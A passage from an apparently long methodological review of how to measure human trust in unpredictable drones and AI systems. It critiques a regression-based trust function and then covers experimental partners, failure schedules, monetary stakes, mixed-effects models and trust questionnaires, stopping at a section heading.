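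Each participant completed three 30-second runs with each display, 15 in all, plus two practice runs whenever the display changed. The simulation paused at 10, 20 and 30 seconds, and participants answered the question "How confident are you that the drone would reach its gate?" on a scale from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolutely sure). After the last rating, they filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire with items on frustration and on how well people think they performed.

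### The trust function

Trujillo used linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of several factors that best fits an outcome. The outcome was the rating at 30 seconds:

end confidence = 36 + 0.24 × (rating at 20 s) + 0.21 × (rating at 10 s) + personal group − 9 if deviation is high + 6 if the run is early or late

The personal group adds 15 points for participants with low frustration and good performance, 9 for those in the middle, and none for those with high frustration and poor performance. As an example, the table shows how the prediction is calculated for a participant in the middle group who answers 60 at the first pause and 70 at the second on an early run with high deviation.

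| Term | Effect on the prediction | Relative importance | In this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 36 | – | 36 |
| Rating at 20 s | 0.24 per point | 0.16 | 16.8 |
| Rating at 10 s | 0.21 per point | 0.15 | 12.6 |
| Personal group | 15, 9 or 0 | 0.30 | 9 |
| Path deviation | −9 if high | 0.24 | −9 |
| Position of the run | +6 if early or late | 0.10 | 6 |
| Predicted end confidence | | | 71.4 |

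With the same ratings, the prediction would be 77.4 for someone in the top group and 62.4 for someone in the bottom group. The importance figures measure how much the equation uses each factor, not how accurate its predictions are. The two earlier ratings together have an importance of 0.31, about the same as the personal group.

The equation cannot predict a rating below 27, even for a frustrated participant who answered 0 at both earlier pauses. It therefore cannot match the rating of someone who is sure the drone has missed, arguably the one a designer would most want to predict. It can also predict ratings as high as 102, although the scale stops at 100.

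Trujillo suggests that confidence was lower in the middle runs because participants' attention lagged. But participants did all three runs with one display before moving to the next, so the first and last runs also used the first and last displays. Trujillo does not report whether the order of the displays varied between participants. If it did not, the six points could reflect the displays rather than attention.

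### How well the equation fits

Trujillo reports an accuracy of 62%. According to IBM's manual for the statistics software, "accuracy" here is 100 times the adjusted R², which is the share of the variation in ratings that the equation accounts for, adjusted down for the number of terms. It is not the percentage of predictions that were right. The equation leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained.

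For eight of the nine participants, the average gap between predicted and actual rating was between 5.5 and 10.4 points. For the ninth it was 24.6. The average across all nine is about 10 points, which Trujillo calls fairly accurate, and without the ninth it would be about 8. Single predictions could be much worse. One participant had an average error of 9.5 points but a largest error of 40.4. The average across participants is also of limited use to a designer who has to adapt a display to one operator, since that operator might be like the ninth.

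These errors are probably smaller than the equation would make on new ratings, because Trujillo calculated them from the ratings used to fit it. The personal groups make the problem worse. Trujillo calls this term "personality" but reports no personality test and doesn't say how participants were grouped. By default, IBM's software merges categories that have a similar relationship to the outcome. If Trujillo entered each participant as a category, the software would have grouped people who gave similar end ratings. Someone with high end ratings would then be in the high group, and the equation would use that membership to predict those same ratings.

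*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* illustrates how misleading this can be with a hypothetical program that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. If the program has already seen nine recordings of each person, it will classify the tenth with 100% accuracy, because it can match the speed to the person. It will be right only about half the time on people it has never seen. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* found the same effect in real data, where performance looked significantly better when the same people appeared in both the fitting and the test data. Trujillo's check was weaker still, because it held back neither people nor runs.

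A fairer test would fit the equation to eight participants, predict the ninth, and repeat this for each person in turn. But nobody could assign the ninth participant to a group until that person had flown and filled in the workload questionnaire, and the choice of group alone can shift a prediction by 15 points.

The p-values Trujillo used to decide which factors mattered also call for caution, because they probably overstate the evidence. Linear regression assumes independent observations, according to IBM's manual, but the 135 end ratings came from only nine people, and one person's 15 answers tend to resemble each other. A multilevel model would handle this better because it estimates how much people differ from one another as well as how each responds to the flights.

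### What the ratings measure

Trujillo uses "confidence" and "trust" almost interchangeably. Answering the question required forecasting an outcome, which fits a definition of trust as an expectation but does not capture trust as an attitude, which is how Lee and See define it.

It is also unclear what the participants had confidence in. Trujillo describes the ratings as confidence in the machine's prediction, but the question was about the drone reaching its gate. If all four dots are red and the participant trusts the display, they should give a low rating. An experimenter who reads that rating as low trust in "the system" would be wrong about the participant's trust in the display.

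The last pause makes the ratings even harder to interpret. The drone was due at its gate at 30 seconds, so participants could largely see how far off it was, and the end rating may be closer to a report of what had just happened than to a forecast. If so, the equation lacks the most obvious predictor, the drone's actual distance from the gate at that moment. It includes only the scenario's deviation level, and a drone with wide limits can still finish near the centre by chance.

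Nothing in the reported procedure gave participants a stake in the result. They could not take control of the drone, and Trujillo mentions no payment or penalty tied to its arrival. Mayer's definition of trust requires vulnerability, so by that definition the study did not measure trust. It also cannot show whether someone who rates their confidence at 71 would leave the drone alone or override it, although needless overriding was one of the dangers that motivated the research.

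The type of display did not enter the equation, which is surprising because the study was about showing people what a drone might do. Trujillo attributes this to the displays making deviations more visible, so the deviation term may have absorbed their effect. The earlier ratings could have absorbed it too. If a better display raised the ratings at 10 and 20 seconds by 10 points each, the equation would add 4.5 points to the end rating without any term for the display. With only 27 runs per display across all participants, the study could also easily have missed a modest effect. The result therefore does not show that displays make no difference.

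Trujillo hoped that such a function would let a system anticipate changes in trust and adjust the information it shows. But the function is supposed to replace subjective measures with objective ones, and two of its five inputs are the operator's own ratings, while a third seems to depend on a questionnaire. The system would have to interrupt the operator twice in 20 seconds to predict an answer 10 seconds later, when it could simply ask again. Models that follow trust over longer periods are more likely to be useful.

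### More data or another design

Trujillo calls the results preliminary because they come from a few short runs with few people, and asks for more runs and more participants. Trujillo, Gregory and Ackerman later wrote in *Evolving Relationship between Humans and Machines* that trust between teammates rests on experience and predictable behaviour. Seven and a half minutes of flight gives a participant little experience, so longer sessions would help show whether the early-and-late effect is real. More participants would make every coefficient more precise and show whether the ninth person was unusual.

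More participants would also allow a proper test on new people. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* warns that in a small data set, even holding out all of a person's data can mislead, because the researchers have seen everyone's data and may have adjusted the model to suit. It recommends either a large test set kept separate from the start or a replication with a plan registered beforehand.

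Trujillo also expects a larger pool to remove the need to tune the function to each person. That seems optimistic. A larger study would give a more precise estimate of how much people differ, but not of where a new operator falls in that range. To predict that before the first flight, the experimenter has to measure something about the operator, such as propensity to trust.

Some of the other problems could be addressed just by reanalyzing the existing ratings. Trujillo could test whether the display affected the rating at 10 seconds, before any earlier answer could absorb the effect. Trujillo could also compare the equation with the simple rule that people repeat their previous answer. If the rule predicted the ratings nearly as well, the rest of the equation would add little.

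A thousand more participants would not fix the problems with the question, the stakes or the timing, but a redesign could. The new version could pause at 25 seconds instead of 30 and ask separate questions about the drone, the display's prediction and trust as an attitude. It could let participants pay a small sum to replace the drone and give them a bonus for each acceptable arrival, so that their choices would show how much they relied on the drone. Varying the order of the displays between participants would separate the effect of each display from the effect of time. To test the original premise, the experimenter would also have to tell some participants the drone's verified limits and leave others to guess, because Trujillo's displays showed which arrivals were acceptable and what the drone would probably do, but not what it was guaranteed to do.

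Several of these changes are practical in a small laboratory. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (2025), twelve people worked with a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. The researchers gave them Lee and See's definition of trust, paid performance bonuses, and let them review and overrule the system's classifications. The resulting model explained 64% of the variation in trust ratings on trials that were not used to fit it. That is close to Trujillo's 62%, but on a much harder test. The researchers have not yet tested the model on new people.

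## Building an unpredictable machine partner

An experimenter who studies trust in an unpredictable drone has to decide how unpredictable to let it be. If the drone varies freely, each participant works with a slightly different version of it, and differences in trust may come from chance differences in its behaviour. If the experimenter scripts every move, all participants get the same drone, but it is no longer the non-deterministic system the experiment was meant to study. Most experiments fix the parts of the behaviour that matter to the comparison and let the rest vary.

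### From fixed scripts to live models

The simplest machine partner follows a fixed script. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (Proctor, 2023) describes trials of a small self-driving pod at Jaguar Land Rover. The pod could navigate on its own, but Proctor had it follow preset waypoints so that every passenger got the same ride and the same staged mishap. The pod still drove without a human, but it made few of the choices that would make a fully self-driving vehicle hard to predict.

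Recorded or seeded randomness allows more variety. The experimenter draws the random numbers beforehand, or records real runs of the machine, and replays them. Trujillo's chaotic circuit served the same purpose without random numbers. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which exactly one, three or five failed. Participants guessed whether each attempt would succeed, but the researchers had already chosen the failures. A recording is less useful when participants can intervene, because a recorded drone cannot obey an order to turn back.

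A live autonomous agent can respond to what a participant does. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports data from 119 people who played three four-minute rounds of a cooperative game, each with a different agent. The researchers limited how often the agents could act, to match the speed of an average human player, but did not restrict which actions they chose. Participants trusted the paper's new agent more than one of the other two. They also scored more points with it, and the agents differed in many other ways, so the experiment cannot show which difference led to the higher trust.

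Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a good way to control a live language model's accuracy without scripting its wording. They told the model which answer to argue for, so its advice in the first four conversations was right every time, half the time or never. However, the model had trouble defending some of the wrong answers coherently, so participants may have reacted to the incoherence as well as to the error.

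| Partner | Realism | Repeatability | Experimenter's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Low, because it cannot adapt | Complete | Complete |
| Recorded or seeded randomness | Moderate | Complete until the participant intervenes | High |
| Wizard of Oz | High if the hidden person is quick and consistent | Depends on that person's script and training | High over outcomes, lower over timing |
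| Live autonomous agent | High | Low, unless the task and the random draws stay fixed | Low beyond the choice of agent and task |
| Live language model | High | Low for wording, high for outcomes if the experimenter assigns them | Moderate |

Seeded randomness with a set number of failures is usually the best choice for studying how people respond to failure, but only a live system can show whether people trust a particular product.

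### The person behind the machine

In a Wizard of Oz experiment, a hidden person, the "wizard", plays the part of the machine. According to *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024), Kelley named the method in 1983 and used it to simulate a calendar program that people could operate in ordinary language. *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable* (2026) describes how developers were meant to gradually replace the wizard with code, checking that the system did not get worse, and argues that robotics researchers have largely forgotten this. If the wizard is never replaced, participants may be trusting abilities that the finished robot will not have.

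A human wizard is also non-deterministic, because people get tired, learn, and may go easy on a struggling participant. In 2012 Riek reviewed 54 Wizard of Oz experiments with robots and found that only 3.7% reported measuring the wizard's errors and 5.4% reported training the wizard beforehand. Most (90.7%) restricted what the wizard could make the robot do, but only 11% restricted what the wizard could perceive. A wizard who hears a participant sigh may respond to it, even though the real robot would miss it.

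Even the wizard's controls can affect the result. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, Torubarova, Miniota and Pereira (2026) had five wizards hold 75 conversations with 25 people through a robot head, using three interfaces. Silences were longest when the wizard read a transcript and clicked on prepared sentences. Users preferred the robot when the wizard wore a virtual-reality headset and spoke freely, but that version also used the wizard's natural voice, which may explain some of the preference.

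A strict script helps limit the wizard's bias. In *Too good to be true* (2024), the only wizard was the main researcher, who knew the hypotheses and followed a detailed protocol for this reason. A protocol controls wording more easily than timing, so it is safer to use a wizard who does not know the hypotheses or the participant's condition. The experimenter should report the wizard's training, errors and delays. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) follows Riek's reporting guidelines and notes that the researchers repeated a test after the robot malfunctioned once. In a trust experiment, repeating the test would not undo what the participant had seen, so the experimenter should log the malfunction as a failure.

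The method also depends on deception. *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (2021) notes that researchers have no standard practice for handling it, and warns that participants who leave overestimating what robots can do may lose trust in robots they meet later. A debriefing should therefore explain what the robot could do by itself.

### Twenty trials at 80% reliability

Suppose an experimenter sets a drone to succeed with probability 0.8 on each of 20 independent searches. The expected number of successes is 20 × 0.8 = 16, and the standard deviation is √(20 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 1.8. Participants can therefore see quite different numbers of successes, even though the drone's settings are the same for all of them.

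| Successes in 20 trials | Realised reliability | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| 13 or fewer | 65% or less | 8.7% |
| 14 or 15 | 70–75% | 28.4% |
| 16 | 80% | 21.8% |
| 17 or 18 | 85–90% | 34.2% |
| 19 or 20 | 95–100% | 6.9% |

About one participant in twelve sees 13 successes or fewer, and barely a fifth see the reliability that the experimenter set.

Chance variation in the machine's successes can hide a real effect. Suppose ten people use a drone set to succeed 80% of the time and another ten use one set to 70%. On average, the success rates the two groups see will differ by ten percentage points, but in about one such experiment in seven the difference will be five points or less. If one person is picked at random from each group, there is a 29% chance that the person with the worse drone saw at least as many successes as the other.

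Chance can also produce what looks like a treatment effect. Suppose both groups use the 80% drone, and one group also gets a display that explains the drone's decisions. In nearly a quarter of such experiments, realised reliability will differ between the groups by at least five percentage points. If the drone happens to perform better for the group with the display, the experimenter may attribute the resulting trust to the display.

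An ordinary significance test accounts for this luck if each participant has their own random sequence, because the luck then also increases the spread within each group. If the experimenter generates one sequence per group, the test does not account for it, because one unlucky draw affects all ten people in a group and the test assumes their ratings are independent.

### Failure schedules and yoked participants

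The experimenter can remove most of this luck before the first participant arrives:

1. **Fix the number of failures.** Every participant with the 80% drone gets exactly four failures in 20 trials.
2. **Spread them out.** Splitting the trials into two blocks of ten, with two failures placed at random in each, prevents all four from falling at the start. Smaller blocks spread failures more evenly but are easier to see through. With one failure in every five trials, a participant who has worked out the pattern knows after each failure that the rest of the block is safe.
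3. **Yoke the participants.** Each schedule goes to one person in every condition, so that someone with the explanatory display and someone without it see the same successes and failures in the same order.
4. **Log what happened.** The log should record each attempt, its outcome, and whether the participant saw it. Software crashes and wizards' mistakes can make the realised schedule differ from the planned one.

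A real drone sometimes fails four times in a row, but only about one in 2,000 balanced schedules of this kind contains such a streak. An experimenter who wants to know how people respond to a bad streak has to schedule one deliberately.

Realised reliability should count only the logged outcomes that participants could judge, since they may not recognise every failure. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. People who did not get this feedback followed them 38% and 48% of the time, respectively. They had received the same kind of bad advice but could not tell that it was bad.

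### When the machine fails, and how

Two participants who see the same number of failures can still differ in trust because the failures happen at different times. Proctor gave two groups of 25 people nine short rides each, with a staged near-collision on one ride. The group that experienced it on the fifth ride lost trust but recovered at once, and by the seventh ride trusted the pod more than before the incident. The group that experienced it on the first ride had a similar drop but took about seven rides to recover. Both groups had a realised reliability of eight rides in nine and reported the same trust after the ninth ride. An experimenter who measured trust only then would have missed the difference, and one who measured it only after the third ride might have concluded that the groups had ridden different machines. Proctor tested the groups in separate trials instead of assigning people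 to them at random, so the comparison needs a larger replication.

The gap between the last failure and the rating may matter too. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) summarises research on people who learn the odds by experience. They tend to give rare events too little weight, and their sensitivity to a rare event falls to a low about three trials after it, then rises to a peak about 12 to 15 trials after it. That research concerned choices between options, not trust in a machine, but it is a good reason to keep the same gap before each rating in all conditions.

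Machines also fail in different ways. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot arm. The robot worked properly in the first puzzle so that participants could learn its normal behaviour, then failed in the second, fourth and sixth. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or moved its gripper as if holding a piece it had failed to pick up. The type of failure strongly affected trust, but whether it was the second or third failure made no detectable difference. Admitting the mistake helped after the other two types of failure but not after a freeze.

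However, in each puzzle the robot always froze on its second piece, misplaced its third and failed to grasp its fourth, so part of the effect of failure type may be due to how close the puzzle was to completion. An experimenter who uses several kinds of failure should vary when each kind occurs and give every participant the same number of each.

Wilson, Long and colleagues, in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, cite earlier work suggesting that trust suffers more when automation errs on targets that the operator finds easy to identify. Anthis and colleagues expected the same of their diagram tool but found no significant difference in how much people would pay to use it after errors on simple or complex diagrams. Balancing failures across easy and hard trials is a simple precaution in case difficulty does affect trust.

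### Giving participants something to lose

Trust requires vulnerability, but experimenters cannot put people in real danger. Proctor approximated physical risk with a pod that drove towards what looked like a solid wall, stopped abruptly about 15 centimetres away and then lost all power. The wall was a fabric sheet with another 40 to 50 centimetres of free space behind it, and passengers had a seat belt, a radio and an emergency stop button. A surprise like this probably works only once per person.

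Monetary stakes are easier to replicate. In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, Shaw (2022) gave 30 people $50 each and told them they would lose either $10 or $40 if they scored too low in a seven-minute air-defence game. Each participant defended one zone while an autonomous partner defended another. Participants earned more points when the partner destroyed an enemy in the partner's zone than when they destroyed it themselves, so needless interference lowered their scores. Participants with $40 at stake interfered more than those with $10 at stake.

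Shaw treats interference as a sign of low trust. But the people with more at stake also let fewer enemies through, and someone trying harder may interfere more whatever they think of the partner. Mayer's model allows for a third explanation, in which trust stayed the same and perceived risk rose. An experimenter who varies the stakes should ask about trust and risk separately.

Experiments can also create stakes by asking participants to bid. Anthis and colleagues gave participants a sum of money and asked how much they would pay to use the AI tool on a new diagram, with a reward of $0.50 if the tool succeeded. The computer then drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Because the bid affects whether people buy but not what they pay, they do best by bidding what using the tool is worth to them.

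The average bid was $0.27 after one error in ten, $0.24 after three errors and $0.21 after five. A risk-neutral person would pay up to $0.27 for a 54% chance of winning $0.50, and up to $0.21 for a 42% chance. The tool's demonstrated success rate fell much further, from 90% to 50%. But participants wrote the new prompts themselves, so doubts about their own skill may have lowered all the bids.

### Separating people from runs

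Even with good schedules, some participants give high ratings to everything and some runs alarm everyone. A mixed-effects model estimates both kinds of variation. If each person rates the drone after several recorded runs, and several people see each run, the experimenter can fit

trust(i, s) = β₀ + β₁ · display(i) + β₂ · R(i, s) + β₃ · order(i, s) + u(i) + v(s) + e(i, s)

Here i is a person and s is a run. Display is 1 for people with the explanatory display and 0 for the others, R is the realised reliability the person had seen by the time of the rating, and order is the run's place in that person's session. The β terms are fixed effects, which apply to everyone. The last three terms are random effects, and the model estimates how widely each varies. The term u(i) is how far person i tends to rate above or below average, v(s) is how far run s raises or lowers everyone's ratings, and e(i,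 s) is whatever remains.

Yoking makes v measurable. If only one person sees each run, as with a live machine, the model cannot separate the effect of an alarming run from an odd rating, so v becomes part of e.

The estimates also help researchers decide whether to spend their next budget on more people or more runs. Suppose that, on a 100-point scale, the standard deviations are 12 for people, 5 for runs and 9 for the remainder. With 20 people per group and the same ten runs in both groups, run differences cancel out, and the standard error of the difference between groups is √(2 × (12²/20 + 9²/200)), or about 3.9 points. Doubling the number of people reduces it to about 2.8, while doubling the number of runs barely changes it.

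Researchers adapt the model to their data in published studies. Tabatabaei and colleagues included random effects for people and questionnaire items, and treated the seven points of the scale as ordered categories rather than equal steps. An experimenter who suspects that some people react more strongly to failures can let β₂ vary between people.

Including realised reliability (R) in the model can mislead in two situations. The first is when the experiment compares a drone that is 90% reliable with one that is 70% reliable. The condition affects trust mainly through R, so controlling for R removes most of the effect under study, and the experimenter should first fit the model without it. The second is when participants decide how often to use the drone. Someone who stops using it after two early failures never sees it recover, so a low R is partly a result of distrust as well as a cause.

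### Manipulation checks and the 22 operators

A manipulation check tests whether participants noticed what the experimenter changed. After collecting the trust ratings, so that the questions don't influence them, the experimenter might ask participants roughly how many of the 20 searches failed, how much they felt they could lose, and whether they thought a person was controlling the drone. The experimenter can check answers to the first question against the log.

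Wilson and colleagues show why passing a check is not enough. They wanted a reliable way to raise or lower trust for later research at a US Army laboratory, and recruited 22 trained drone operators. Each flew a 60-minute mission in the Army's simulator while a target-identification aid reported enemy vehicles. The aid was 90% accurate for half the operators and 70% accurate for the rest, and its errors were false alarms. Both groups otherwise faced identical threats.

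Operators with the more reliable aid agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently, so they had apparently noticed the difference. But scores on two standard trust questionnaires did not differ measurably between the groups (p = 0.77 and p = 0.82). The t-value of 3.0 printed beside the first result is probably a misprint for 0.30, since 3.0 would imply a p-value below 0.01.

The study was too small to show that reliability doesn't matter. Wilson and colleagues planned for 34 operators, but the pandemic cut recruitment short, leaving 11 people per group. That gave them about a 60% chance of detecting the difference they expected, which was one standard deviation, and about a 20% chance of detecting a difference half that size. The difference they observed was less than 0.2 standard deviations.

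The design may also have weakened the effect. Operators had to verify every alert, so a false alarm only took a little of their time. The aid was part of a secondary task, and the $100 gift card did not depend on results. A check on consistency was also a poor choice, because consistency is close to what trust questionnaires measure. Asking operators to estimate the number of false alarms would have shown more directly what they had noticed.

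Two other results suggest an effect. Operators with the better aid agreed more strongly that, when uncertain, they would believe the system over themselves. In an analysis that included tiredness, they also trusted the aid more, especially if they were very tired. But that analysis divided 22 people into six groups, and tiredness was measured after the mission, by which time an hour of false alarms could have tired them. It is safest to pilot the manipulation, with stakes and enough people, before building a larger experiment on it.

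### Running a live language model

A language-model partner can behave differently from one participant to the next even when the experimenter changes nothing. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts to two older models. At temperature zero, the share of distinct outputs was about 0.24 for one model and 0.09 for the other. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new answer. These figures measure differences in wording, and two differently worded answers may both be right, so the experimenter also has to score each output as a success or failure.

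Temperature zero may not even be available. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, reports that some reasoning models do not accept it. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a fixed seed does not guarantee the same output either. It recommends treating such settings as partial measures and archiving the raw output as well. The same practice suits trust experiments, for which the experimenter should fix and record:

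- the exact model version and the dates of the sessions, plus a checksum for a model run on the laboratory's own computer
- the full prompt, including hidden instructions, the conversation so far and any tools the model can use
- the temperature, seed, length limit and other sampling settings, including those left at their defaults
- the model's complete output, every tool call and its result, what the participant actually saw, and how long they waited for it

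The transcripts matter most, because a hosted model may no longer exist when someone wants to repeat the study, but researchers can still use them to see what each participant experienced. They also help readers compare experiments. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots driven by language models and found mostly exploratory work with widely differing set-ups and measures.

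For one-off advice, the experimenter can collect many outputs beforehand, sort them into successes and failures, and present them on a balanced schedule. Longer conversations need a live model, because each reply depends on what the participant has just written. In that case, the experimenter should alternate between conditions throughout the study instead of finishing one before starting the next, so that if the provider changes the model partway through, the change affects both conditions about equally.

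## Measuring trust with questionnaires

Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig et al., 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires. Questionnaires suit the definition of trust as an attitude, since only participants can report their own attitudes. But the score also depends on which questions the experimenter chooses, how participants understand them, and how the experimenter combines the answers.

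### Writing items and finding factors

A trust scale is a set of statements, called items, that participants rate and the researcher combines into one or more scores. Its developers start from a definition of trust, write many more items than they need, and ask experts whether the items cover the whole definition and nothing else. Kristin Schaefer, for example, started with 172 items for her scale of trust in robots and finished with a 40-item version and a 14-item version.

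Questionnaire developers often mix favourable and unfavourable statements because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Razin and Feigh warn that the unfavourable statements can then group together in the analysis simply because they are unfavourable. Statements that share a phrase can also group together for that reason alone.

The developers then give the items to a large sample of people and use factor analysis to find groups of items that people answer in similar ways. If people who call a drone competent also tend to call it skilled, one underlying factor may explain both answers. An item's loading, usually between −1 and 1, measures how closely the item is related to a factor. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much variation the factor accounts for, with 1 equal to the variation of a single item. A common rule is to keep only factors with eigenvalues above 1.

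*Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) is a typical example. The researchers tested 33 items, and two methods for choosing the number of factors both gave two, which they called cognitive and affective trust. They dropped six items that did not fit well and repeated the analysis on the remaining 27. The two factors correlated at 0.78, so people with high cognitive trust mostly had high affective trust too. The researchers could measure this correlation because they used an oblique rotation, which lets factors correlate. An orthogonal rotation forces factors to be uncorrelated, which rarely makes sense for aspects of trust.

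An exploratory analysis like this finds a structure in the data. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers specify the structure beforehand and test how well it reproduces the correlations between items, preferably in new data. By common rules of thumb, a model fits well if its RMSEA (a measure of misfit) is below 0.06 and its CFI (a comparison with a model in which the items are unrelated) is at least 0.95.

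### Alpha and omega

Internal consistency is the degree to which people answer the items of a scale in similar ways. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha. For k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Suppose a scale has four items whose variances sum to 4, and the total score has a variance of 10. Then α = 4/3 × (1 − 4/10) = 0.8. If the items were unrelated, the total score would also have a variance of 4, and α would be zero. Razin and Feigh recommend an α of at least 0.7 for an experimental scale and 0.8 for an established one. They are also wary of values above 0.95, because the items may be redundant.

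Alpha rises with the number of items. If each of the four items has a variance of 1, their average correlation is 0.5. Twelve items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of 0.92, although no single item would be better.

A high alpha also does not show that a scale measures only one thing. A 12-item scale could have one group of five items and another of seven, with items correlating at 0.7 within each group and not at all between groups. Its alpha would be 0.85, even though it measures two unrelated things.

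Alpha also assumes that every item reflects the underlying attitude equally strongly. McDonald's omega drops this assumption by using the loadings from a factor analysis. For a scale with one factor,

ω = (sum of loadings)² / [(sum of loadings)² + sum of error variances]

If four standardised items have loadings of 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, omega is 0.76 and alpha is 0.71. When the loadings are similar, the two are nearly equal. Scharowski and colleagues, for instance, report an alpha of 0.94 and an omega of 0.95 for the same seven items. Omega's greater advantage is that one version, hierarchical omega, estimates how much of the variation in the total score comes from a single general factor. It would be close to zero in the example with two unrelated groups of items, a sign that the researcher should not add the groups together.

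### Testing what the scores mean

A scale may give consistent scores but measure the wrong thing, so developers also test its validity. Convergent validity means that scores correlate with measures of related things. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) expected people's trust in an AI system to correlate with their propensity to trust machines, and it usually did. Trust in the system mostly did not correlate with propensity to trust other people. An experimenter who wants to measure propensity to trust before a drone experiment should therefore ask participants about machines rather than about other people.

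A questionnaire has discriminant validity when its scores do not correlate too closely with measures of different things. Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between general trust and trust in a particular situation, and concluded that the two differ because the correlation was below 1. This is weak evidence, because measurement error alone would keep the correlation below 1.

A trust questionnaire has predictive validity if its scores predict an outcome of interest, ideally behaviour. In the first two of McGrath and colleagues' four studies, a model that included trust explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intention to use the system. But participants stated their intention just after rating their trust, on a similar seven-point scale, and they had only read about the system. A scale that predicts stated intention may still predict poorly whether an operator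 takes back control of a drone.

### Jian, Bisantz and Drury's twelve items

In 2000, Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published the most widely used trust scale. About a fifth of the 173 experiments in Razin and Feigh's review used it. Researchers call it TAS, TPA, TIA or TIAS, so it is easy to confuse with Moritz Körber's later Trust in Automation scale (TiA). Participants rate 12 statements about "the system" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "The system is reliable".

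Jian and colleagues developed their questionnaire from words instead of a theory of trust. They reduced 176 words to 30 and had people rate how closely each was related to trust and distrust. The participants considered trust in general, trust between people, or trust between people and machines. A cluster analysis of data from 30 students then grouped words with similar meanings, and the clusters became the questionnaire items.

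Razin and Feigh point out that the final items in Jian and colleagues' scale follow the clusters for trust between people, not those for trust in machines. The item "The system is reliable" represents a cluster that also includes honesty, promise, friendship and love. In the machine clusters, reliability is grouped with security, and integrity is separate from honour, perhaps because people think of a machine's integrity as soundness rather than virtue. Jian and colleagues also kept the most emotionally charged words, and so dropped "competence" and "predictability". Researchers still often use the scale to measure trust in a machine's abilities.

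The wording of the items is another problem. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue at George Mason University, note that Jian and colleagues tested words but published statements, without reporting how they derived the statements from the words. It is unclear whether they tested the statements. The paper also does not define trust or report any test of reliability or validity, and the scale meets only 46% of the database's guidelines.

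A scale with odd origins can still work, so later studies of its performance matter more. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’* that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings. An average of 5 out of 7 is therefore poor evidence that people trust a drone, although a difference between two groups who used the same scale can be informative.

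### Are trust and distrust opposites?

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. They recommended reversing the scores on the distrust items, so that 7 becomes 1, and adding them to the other scores. Their main evidence was a correlation of about −0.95 between ratings of how strongly words were associated with trust and with distrust. This shows that words associated with trust are seldom associated with distrust, but it does not rule out someone both trusting and distrusting the same drone.

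People could plausibly have such mixed feelings about a machine that performs unevenly. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references. A single score hides this mixture of trust and distrust. Someone who marks 6 on all 12 items reports strong trust and strong distrust, but gets a combined score of 4.3, close to the 4 that someone with no opinion would get. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) objects to the combined score for similar reasons, and cites studies of online banking and shopping in which trust and distrust coexisted.

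Randall Spain and colleagues tested the structure in 2008 with 60 students who did a monitoring task with an automated aid. A model with two correlated factors fitted better than a one-factor model. Scharowski and colleagues repeated the test with 1,485 people, each of whom watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One machine performed well and the other badly. The one-factor model fitted poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.157 and a CFI of 0.887. The two-factor model fitted better, with values of 0.103 and 0.952, but its RMSEA was still well above the usual limit of 0.06.

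Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70 in this study. That figure pools people who watched a good machine with people who watched a bad one, and the difference between the videos strengthens the negative correlation. The groups' means and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video.

However, people may respond differently to favourable and unfavourable statements, as Scharowski and colleagues concede. They also argue that trust and distrust relate differently to emotion. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at 0.46 with distrust and −0.32 with trust. Wording could also explain this pattern, if some people agree more readily with pleasant words and others with unpleasant ones.

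Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by writing trust items that are unfavourable ("The drone is unreliable") and distrust items that are not ("It is wise to keep checking the drone"). Distrust would look like a separate attitude if the items still grouped by topic, but the second factor would be an artefact of the wording if they grouped by tone.

### The Army's analysis of six experiments

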